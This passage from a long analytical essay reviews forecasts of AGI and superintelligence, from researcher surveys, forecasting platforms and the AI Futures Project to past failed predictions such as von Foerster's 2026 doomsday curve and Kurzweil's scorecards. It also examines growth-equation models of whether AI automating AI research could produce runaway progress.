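The 2016 row converts the 45 and 122 years that *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives for the first round. The gap has narrowed since 2022, but the newest survey still has no explanation for its size. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggested that respondents might expect people to bar AI from at least one job. That expectation would be reasonable, but respondents would have had to overlook the definition, which concerns only whether machines *could be built* to do the work.

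The 2018 conference survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggests another explanation. Its respondents gave even odds that AI could automate 90 per cent of current human tasks in 25 years and 99 per cent in 50, so they expected the step from 90 to 99 per cent to take as long as everything before it. A forecast for automating every task would then depend mostly on the few that are hardest to automate. People asked about whole occupations may picture those tasks more vividly, perhaps by thinking of a surgeon or a nursery teacher, and give a later date. This is a guess, but a survey could test it by asking the same people about both tasks and occupations.

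The date also depends on how the answers are analysed. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combined the 2023 answers to the questions about tasks and occupations, fitted more flexible curves and took the median across respondents instead of the average. This gave a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. The paper also found that people report the date for tasks, 2047, far more often than the later, conflicting date for occupations, although the survey gives the two equal prominence.

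The surveys give good evidence that researchers now expect earlier dates. The date for tasks was almost the same in 2016 and 2022, and a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave 2060. The date for tasks then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 round, which included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the year after that round. Since the questions' wording hardly changed, the trend is more trustworthy than any single date.

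### Tallies of thousands of predictions

Popular articles often pool such results into one impressive number. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) cites 9,800 predictions, a count it credits to the research firm AIMultiple. It also cites an academic consensus, based on eight surveys, of even odds between 2040 and 2050. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the same range from a poll whose first results appeared in 2014. The poll covered 170 people, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

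Large surveys of AI researchers are rare. AI Impacts' four rounds had 352, about 700, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents, or about 5,400 in total, and most other surveys had a few hundred at most. A total near 10,000 almost certainly counts the same population several times or adds other kinds of forecasters, such as the roughly 2,000 contributors to Metaculus. Pooling surveys reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the differences caused by the wording of the questions, the choice of respondents and the year of asking.

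### Panels, platforms and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI more carefully than most. The system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In most respects this is an easier target than AI Impacts' "every task", because it leaves out physical work and allows some failures and a higher price. The panel's experts still gave a later date than the surveyed researchers, 2050 instead of 2042. They seem to be more cautious, although part of the difference may come from the requirement that most of the panel agree that AGI exists.

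Their median date of 2050 also assumes that the event happens before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so without that assumption the chance reaches 50 per cent somewhere between those years. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

Metaculus contributors can update their forecasts whenever news arrives, so the forecasts don't go stale the way a survey does. In 2020, according to TechBullion, they put AGI about fifty years away. By early 2026 their median was 2033, and that July Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032. The same list gave a date four years earlier for "weakly general AI", so here too the date depends on the event chosen. The contributors are volunteers, and they have little chance to learn from their mistakes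 on a question that may not resolve for a decade.

In prediction markets, people bet money on their forecasts. In January 2026, traders on Kalshi gave a 40 per cent chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030, and Polymarket's price implied a 9 per cent chance of AGI by 2027. Such prices are less reliable for distant events, because traders have to tie up money for years to collect on a correct bet. Samotsvety, a team with one of the best records in forecasting competitions, gave even odds of AGI by 2041, also in January 2026. That is eight years later than the Metaculus crowd's date.

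### Extending the trend

Much like Kurzweil, the AI Futures Project extends a measured trend until it reaches a threshold, in this case an AI good enough to replace a company's programmers or researchers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that their older method placed this threshold using the coding "time horizon" measured by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs. Lifland and his colleagues concede that nobody knows which horizon would let a company dismiss its programmers, or whether any finite one would.

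They prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimate how long the uplift *minus one* takes to double. Suppose the uplift is 1.5 now and the excess over 1 doubles every year. Over the next four years, programmers would work 2, 3, 5 and then 9 times as fast as they would without AI.

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The November update, less than three months later, reports that all its authors thought this likely in 2027. Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, summarized in 凤凰网's Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). After eleven weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had gained about 29 points a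 year on an index combining many tests, 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed by October 2026.

Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The figure can be reproduced by adding 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to the normal pace of 1. But when METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The same calculation then gives 1.1 to 2.5, and at the low end there would be very little speed-up to explain. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not account for the change, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version.

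The update applies several methods to the new data and gets dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods use either the METR report or Anthropic's own figures, so they could all be wrong together despite their apparent agreement. The group's earlier model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration this large by November, even for its most aggressive member. As a result, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. During 2025 his median for AGI had moved later, from 2031 to 2035. A forecast that shifts by years within a few months may be tracking the evidence well, but its latest value needs wide margins of error.

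Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but thinks much of it is overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a serious possibility.

The year in a headline may be the forecaster's single most likely year rather than the median. Kokotajlo and colleagues published a scenario in 2025 that they set in 2027 because they thought that year the most likely, though their medians were somewhat later. Someone could give 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every other year less, and still have a median in the mid-2030s.

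### What company heads expect

The heads of AI companies see new systems months before the public does, and they know what they plan to build next. They also use their predictions to raise money, recruit staff and sell products. That interest is a reason to discount their dates, but it doesn't determine them, since Hassabis has much the same interest as Amodei and Musk and is noticeably more cautious than either. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and judged that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters had underestimated progress the most.

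Company heads seldom define what they are predicting. ABC Money quotes Altman as saying in January 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI", which is about method and gives no date. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also argues mainly about method, and has long held that large language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. ABC Money nevertheless counts him among six prize-winners who said in late 2025 that AI had already reached human level in important cognitive tasks. Even if he agreed with that, we still wouldn't know when he expects AGI.

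The State of AI Report has the same weakness. It grades its own predictions every year, and Lee asks how it could grade "AGI 2027" when it has not defined AGI. Without a definition, a generous judge and a strict one could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Few forecasters give dates for both AGI and superintelligence, but the Cybernews poll asked 103 researchers about each. According to Playtech, 22.3 per cent thought that AGI already existed, and 5.9 per cent thought that superintelligence did. Another 20.6 per cent expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and 12.7 per cent thought it might take more than 25.

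Researchers used to be much more doubtful. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* describes a poll in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence. None of those who replied expected it within ten years, 67.5 per cent chose "in more than 25 years" and 25 per cent chose "never". The poll gives no median date because "in more than 25 years" could mean 26 years or a thousand.

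Lifland and colleagues expect a short gap. They say AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It might arrive before AGI, because it needs to excel only at AI research. It could then help build AI that excels at everything else, which is why they give a 35–65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. One model in their update, by the researcher Tom Davidson, puts superintelligence about a year away, assuming that better software can keep progress accelerating without more chips.

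Kurzweil, by contrast, leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and his Singularity. No trend line measures this interval, so estimates depend on how much faster research would go if machines did all of it, and so far they have done only part. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years, but adds that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days.

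The length of the gap also depends on where it starts. An AI that meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition already outperforms most professionals in every desk job, so it has less far to go than one that only matches an ordinary person at a range of tasks.

### Dates for the merger

None of the events in the table involves a human brain. Of the forecasters mentioned so far, only Kurzweil gives dates for a merger, so there is no survey median to compare with his forecast that brains will be linked to the cloud in the 2030s.

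The existing surveys would not be a good way to get a date for human-machine merger, because their respondents know about machine learning, not surgery or neuroscience. Someone can expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without having any opinion about brain implants.

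## How well have earlier dates held up?

Since the 1960s, forecasters have named years in which superhuman machines would arrive, and many of those years have passed without any appearing. Forecasts of cheaper hardware were more accurate than forecasts of machine intelligence, and in the last few years many forecasters have instead underestimated AI. Under one formula, the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a much-quoted date that has now passed.

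### Good, Moravec and Vinge

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century, as organism.earth quotes him, but none did. Taken literally, he claimed only slightly better than even odds, and a forecaster who gives an event a 55 per cent chance should expect to be wrong 45 per cent of the time. He was closer on how such a machine would be built. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading systems are neural networks, though they run as software on digital chips.

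Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, revised his dates several times. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives a candid account of the changes:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips in about ten years, given an Apollo-scale effort |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer in about 20 years, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
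| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

His estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold in 25 years, so computers would need about seven more doublings in power to match it. The early dates also depended on money that nobody offered. The project never began, so nobody can tell whether the 1974 estimate was right.

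Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010. By his own account, Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2004 with 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that $1,000 would buy 100 trillion operations per second in the 2020s. By Kurzweil's figures, $1,000 bought at least 135 trillion in 2023.

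The 2004 machine met Moravec's earlier estimate of what a brain needs, but nobody could make it think. Moravec's explanation was that scientists reserved such machines for physics and AI researchers had to wait for cheap ones. He thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one human when the world already had plenty of humans. This was a poor guess about economics, because AI companies have since spent billions of dollars on computers to train and run their models. A trained model can serve millions of customers at once, so its owner need not compare the machine's price with one worker's wage.

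Moravec's forecasts for robots themselves look worse so far. His 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* predicted person-sized machines with roughly the mind of a lizard by 2010, able to dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Shops in 2010 sold small robot vacuum cleaners, but nothing that could do the other chores. The article's date for a robot with human intellect, 2040, has not yet arrived.

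Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He gave a fixed range because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, and he wanted to avoid doing the same. He added that if he was wrong, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the design of better hardware. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same dates, and computing has continued to get cheaper since. The levelling off never happened, but that is only weak evidence that superhuman intelligence will arrive by the end of 2030.

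### Friday 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published the most precise of the expired dates in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Their paper was titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (Canal 26, *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco*, 2026). It was about human population growth rather than machines, but it is the classic case of a hyperbolic curve that fits past data and then fails to predict what follows.

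Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that humans are different. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming its environment. They therefore let the growth rate per person *rise* with the number of people N:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

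N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error over two millennia was only about 7 per cent. With an exponent so close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves.

Putting the middle of each year into the formula gives the figures below, beside rounded United Nations estimates of the real population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Annual growth the formula requires |
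|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | 72% |

For thirty years the real population was ahead of the curve. Stuart Umpleby, who followed the forecast for decades, titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), population began to fall behind in about 1993, but the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has it still ahead in 1994. The curve and the real population were then so close that the date of the crossover depends on whose population estimates one uses.

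The forecast failed because actual population growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then declined, while the formula required it to keep rising. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and better food had driven the boom by keeping more children alive, not by leading parents to have more. As fewer children died, families chose to have fewer, helped by contraception and the move to cities. Ta Nea's *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026) reproduces a post saying the United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

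*End of the world in 2026?*, an online demonstration of the model, attributes the failed forecast to the lack of any assumption that resources are finite. Some limit had to stop the curve eventually, because no human population could grow by 72 per cent in a year. But people changed their behaviour long before any physical limit forced them to; they did not run out of food or room in the 1960s. The modellers could not have predicted that change from two thousand years of population totals. The demonstration also shows that the data fixed the date only loosely, since a curve that reaches infinity around 2100 fits the record reasonably well too.

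Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would literally become infinite, and the paper gave its date a margin of error of five and a half years either way. He and his colleagues wanted governments to control population growth, and they calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half. It has since fallen by slightly more than half. The post in Ta Nea concludes that the forecast helped prevent the outcome it predicted, but showing this would require evidence that parents or governments acted because of the forecast.

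The paper's confidence in its date now looks misplaced. It claims that Charlemagne could have used the population data of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It treats its own forecast as safer because the forecast extends two millennia of data by only about 4 per cent. That is a short step in years, but the formula has the population double an unlimited number of times in those last 67 years, so the extrapolation was the longest possible in terms of growth.

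### Other hyperbolas

Several researchers have since fitted similar curves. *The Mayan Apocalypse and Gell-Mann's Curve* (Avery, 2012) describes one by the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, in which population equals a constant divided by 2025 − t, and so becomes infinite in 2025. That year, which was also the deadline Henry Adams set for technology, has passed as well.

The economist Michael Kremer gave the pattern a better explanation in 1993. In his model, more people have more ideas, new ideas let the land feed more people, and population growth speeds up. This cycle broke when rising incomes stopped leading families to have more children. Kremer's model allows for this, so it does not predict an infinite population. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman, fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to 12,000 years of economic output and got a median date of 2047 for infinite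 output. Andrey Korotayev reanalysed Kurzweil's list of landmark events in 2018 and found a hyperbola that ends in about 2029. He interpreted that date as the point after which change would slow down, not as the start of a Singularity.

Neither year has arrived, but economic growth is already departing from the hyperbolic curve, as population growth did in the 1970s. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3 per cent a year in recent decades, whereas hyperbolic growth requires a rising rate.

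Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, observe that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software, with AI systems taking the place of Kremer's growing population. They also found that, even when the model is right, exact dates are unreliable if improvements arrive at random, because the explosion then has a range of possible dates. The uncertainty, as a share of the time remaining, does not shrink to zero as the explosion approaches.

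### Kurzweil's scorecards

Kurzweil has made enough checkable predictions for people to score his accuracy, and he puts it at 86 per cent. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book. Hines's *More on technological forecasting accuracy* reports that Kurzweil judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86 per cent combines the first two groups. Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who explains "essentially correct" as off by a year or two.

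The total depends on what counts as one prediction. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* gives another of Kurzweil's tallies for the same book and year, with 108 predictions instead of 147. He graded 89 of them as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, or 94 per cent in total. Andy Hines, also a futurist, graded his own forecasts from the 1990s and got 88 per cent by adding the grades in the same way, so futurists seem to grade their own work generously.

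Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Under his rules, set out in *Assessing Kurzweil*, graders judged only whether a statement was accurate, however trivial, so "Computers will get faster" would count as a success. Even with these lenient rules, only about half the predictions were right, well below 86 per cent. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong calls this result pretty good for a ten-year forecast, and it probably is.

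For the predictions about 2019, Armstrong split the text into 105 statements. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* gave the graders a five-point scale from true to false, and told them to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Slashdot quotes the results, which come from 34 people and 3,078 separate verdicts:

| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
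| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

About half of Kurzweil's predictions held up over ten years, and about a quarter over twenty. Many of the failed predictions may be wrong only about timing, since the graders checked them only against 2019. One commenter on the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology, and pointed out that speech recognition and live captioning had arrived only in the last few years.

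Computing prices support the complaint about hardware. Kurzweil expected a $4,000 computer to match the brain in 2019, but by his own later figures, a computer at that price was still ten to forty times too slow in 2023. His forecast of a merger depends heavily on both hardware and biology, while his date for human-level AI depends more on software.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) collected predictions about AI going back decades and found that many, whenever they were made, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. These data supported Platt's remark to Vinge. A date twenty years away is soon enough to interest funders or readers, but few people will remember to check it when it arrives.

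The paper's other well-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. People who still cite the paper to show that AI researchers know no more than the public are relying on that mistake.

The cluster is a fair reason to distrust anyone who says "twenty years" without an argument, but it fits today's forecasts less well. If forecasters always put AGI twenty years away, the expected date would get one year later every year. Instead, Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029 since 1999, and the Metaculus median has moved decades earlier since 2020, though these dates may still prove wrong.

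### Dates that came too late

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025. This single result is weak evidence, since events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but it is consistent with Todd's broader finding about superforecasters.

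AI Impacts' surveys may show the same error on a larger scale. If the newest date for machines that can do every task, 2042, is right, the forecast researchers gave in 2016 was 19 years too late. But nobody knows yet whether it is right, and people who have just been surprised may overcorrect. A machine winning a mathematics contest earlier than forecast is also weak evidence about when machines will be able to do jobs, where tasks are longer and have no marking scheme.

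*AI 2027* can be checked in more detail because Kokotajlo and colleagues described their scenario in stages, beginning in 2025. When they graded its first year, they judged that measured progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. In the autumn of 2026, however, METR estimated an acceleration that was very unlikely under the same group's model. Within two years, a small team using much the same evidence had both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress.

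### What a record of misses can show

Every predicted date for the Singularity that has already passed was wrong. This is weaker evidence against later predictions than it seems, because people would stop forecasting the Singularity once it had happened. Until then, the list of expired dates would contain only misses, whether the Singularity was a day away or never going to happen.

The missed dates count against particular methods. Von Foerster's date shows that a close fit to two thousand years of data can fail within a generation when people change their behaviour. Moravec's record shows that someone can be right about the price of computing decades ahead and still not know when a computer of a given capacity will think. Sixty years without an ultraintelligent machine should lower confidence in any argument that would have worked as well in 1965 as now. It is much weaker evidence against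 arguments that depend on computing power nobody had until recently.

Adding a fixed number of years to today's forecasts would not reliably correct them. It would have improved most of the dates forecast before 2000, but it would make the 2016 survey answers less accurate if progress continues at its recent pace. Kurzweil's scores suggest that accuracy falls quickly as forecasts look further ahead, which is a reason to trust his 2045 date less than his 2029 date. The scores don't show how much less, because they are based on predictions about displays, telephones and captions, and the Singularity is supposed to be unlike any of these.

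## Could AI that improves AI lead to runaway progress?

Good's date passed without an ultraintelligent machine, but that tells us little about what would happen once one existed. His argument about that has four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
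4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, until machine intelligence had left ours far behind.

The third line follows from the first two. The fourth is a new claim, and Good gave no separate reason for it, though he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) points out that Good's text only implies that the improvement repeats. A machine that designs better than any human may not be able to design something better than itself, and if it can, the improvements may shrink from one machine to the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if part of the process can't keep up with the rest.

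### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues from three premises, which are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for the others. Each premise applies only "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate ban prevents the step.

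Chalmers's argument that AI will lead to AI+ relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that its users can easily improve. If engineers reach human level by training a program, they can probably train a better one soon afterwards. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents have no comparable way to improve the result. Copying a human brain into a computer might not be extendible either, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.

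The step from AI+ to AI++ needs a stronger assumption. Chalmers supposes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this assumption, if people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, it can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the fiftieth machine is about 117 times as intelligent as its human designers. But if each gain is half the previous one (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), no machine in the series is more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than people.

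Chalmers considered such diminishing returns but thought the opposite more likely. He argued that modest differences in ability among humans can make enormous differences to what they design. Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person of his day designed nothing important. The example shows that a small advantage in ability can sometimes have a huge effect, but it is weak evidence that the effect would stay as large for fifty machines in a row.

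It's also unclear what "10 per cent more intelligent" means, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Chalmers therefore applies the argument to any mental capacity, provided that having more of it brings a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with more of it. This is sensible, but he still has to find such a capacity that also correlates with the other abilities people care about. Recent economic models similarly replace intelligence with software quality and the amount of research, which people can at least try to measure.

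### The growth equation

One such model appears in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan and 21 colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They start from an equation that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how output responds when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is lower, they produce less than that because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is 0, a fixed group of researchers improves the software by the same percentage every month. When β is 1, the group adds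 the same absolute amount every month, which is a shrinking percentage of the software's current quality.

With a fixed number of human researchers and any β above 0, percentage growth slows down. Full automation changes this because the researchers are now software themselves, so Chan and colleagues set E equal to kA, where k is a constant. They have two cases in mind. If improved software needs less computing power to run, a company can run more copies on the same chips, and doubling efficiency doubles the workforce. If improved software is more capable instead, they assume that the effective workforce grows in the same proportion, and they admit that this assumption is questionable. Putting kA in place of E gives

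dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β

where c is another constant. The percentage growth rate is then cA^ε, so everything depends on the sign of ε (epsilon). Growth speeds up as the software improves if ε is positive, stays exponential if it is zero, and slows down if it is negative.

Researchers usually state the same condition with the ratio r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when ε is above 0. This ratio is the number of times software quality doubles when research input doubles. If r is 1.4, doubling research input doubles software quality 1.4 times. Each of those doublings also doubles the automated workforce, so the loop returns more research input than went into it. If r is 0.8, it returns less, and progress gradually fades.

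The loop would start with a very large workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, per day. In one set of research tests, AI models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power than today's systems.

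### Is r above 1?

The best available values come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 fitted the model to historical data from three subfields of AI research. As a measure of research labour, they counted the people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of r fell between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates of the exponents and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes ε 0.39 and r about 1.39. (The exponent 1 + ε is also 1.39, but only because β happens to be so close to 1.)

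These numbers are quite uncertain. The 90 per cent ranges for r in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which no runaway happens.

The estimate of λ looks odd too. In the standard version of the model, as Ord sets it out, λ can't be greater than 1, because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. A λ of 1.40 implies that ten times as many researchers would get about 25 times as much done. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the runaway would disappear. This shows how sensitive the result is to λ, though a proper estimate of r with λ capped would require fitting β again.

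AI companies were buying far more chips in the same years that they were hiring more researchers, so some of the gains that the fit attributes to researchers may have come from chips. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make r look too high, but they also give reasons why it might be too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements that engineers make after a model's main training run, and a system with better ideas may be worth more than many copies of the existing one. Existing estimates also use the efficiency of *training* a model, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on the efficiency of *running* one, and this mismatch could push r either way.

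I would not want to bet heavily on either side of 1 with evidence like this.

### A worked example

To get times from the equation, Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software alone is making AI training more efficient. With ε at 0.39, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 1/1.31, or 0.763, times as long.

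The table compares this with steady exponential growth and with an ε of −0.21. If β stays at 1.01, that ε corresponds to an r of about 0.79, which is inside two of the three ranges above.

| Doublings completed | Software quality | Months if ε = 0.39 | Months if ε = 0 | Months if ε = −0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 times | 10.6 | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 64 times | 15.2 | 27.0 | 40.1 |
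| 9 | 512 times | 17.3 | 40.5 | 77.7 |
| Infinitely many | No finite value | 19.0 | Never | Never |

Chan and colleagues stop at the ninth doubling. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks. The whole series adds up to 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or 19 months, so in the model an unlimited number of doublings would fit into the last seven weeks. When ε is −0.21, each doubling takes 1.157 times as long as the one before, so the software still improves without limit but never reaches infinity in a finite time.

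The model fails at 19 months, and nobody in this debate offers that figure as a forecast. Researchers have to solve some problems one after another, chips run at a limited speed, and r must eventually fall below 1 as progress nears physical limits. Economists have tested such equations mainly against growth of a few per cent a year, which is a poor guide to growth of several hundred per cent.

Even as arithmetic, the 19-month figure is sensitive to its assumptions. The 19 months begin only once AI does all the research, which it does not yet do. The starting pace matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. That is one doubling about every nine months, a starting pace that would double the 19 months to 38. The two measures of pace aren't quite comparable,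 but the gap between them is a good reason not to take the 19 months too literally.

### Chance and delay

Li and colleagues kept the equation but let ideas arrive at random moments, more often on average as the software improves. In their model, the explosion is still certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its timing varies more when each idea brings a larger improvement. If each idea improves the software by 1 per cent, the randomness averages out, and the explosion has a 90 per cent chance of happening between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each idea doubles the software's quality, that range widens to 9.7 to 31.9 months, and if each idea improves it tenfold, the range is about 7 to 57 months.

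All of these ranges assume that r is known exactly. Li and colleagues also tried a spread of values that matches the first of the three ranges, 0.73 to 2.09. This gave a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. In those cases the median wait was 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years, because a value barely above 1 makes the explosion certain but very distant. They present these numbers as illustrations of the mathematics.

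A delay in deployment is a bigger obstacle to a singularity than bad luck. A new idea adds to the automated workforce only after a company has trained, tested and deployed a system that uses it. In the delayed versions of the model, Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay prevents the blow-up, however large r is. During each delay period, the only researchers at work are systems finished before the period began. Their number is finite, so they can make only finite progress.

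Growth can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the total number of doublings would eventually double about every six months.

Ord reaches a more general result by considering the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build. Capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if this loop runs infinitely many times before then, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. A system that squared its capability every month would grow extremely fast, but its capability would still be finite on every date. A system that gained just one point per cycle would reach infinity if each cycle took half as long as the last.

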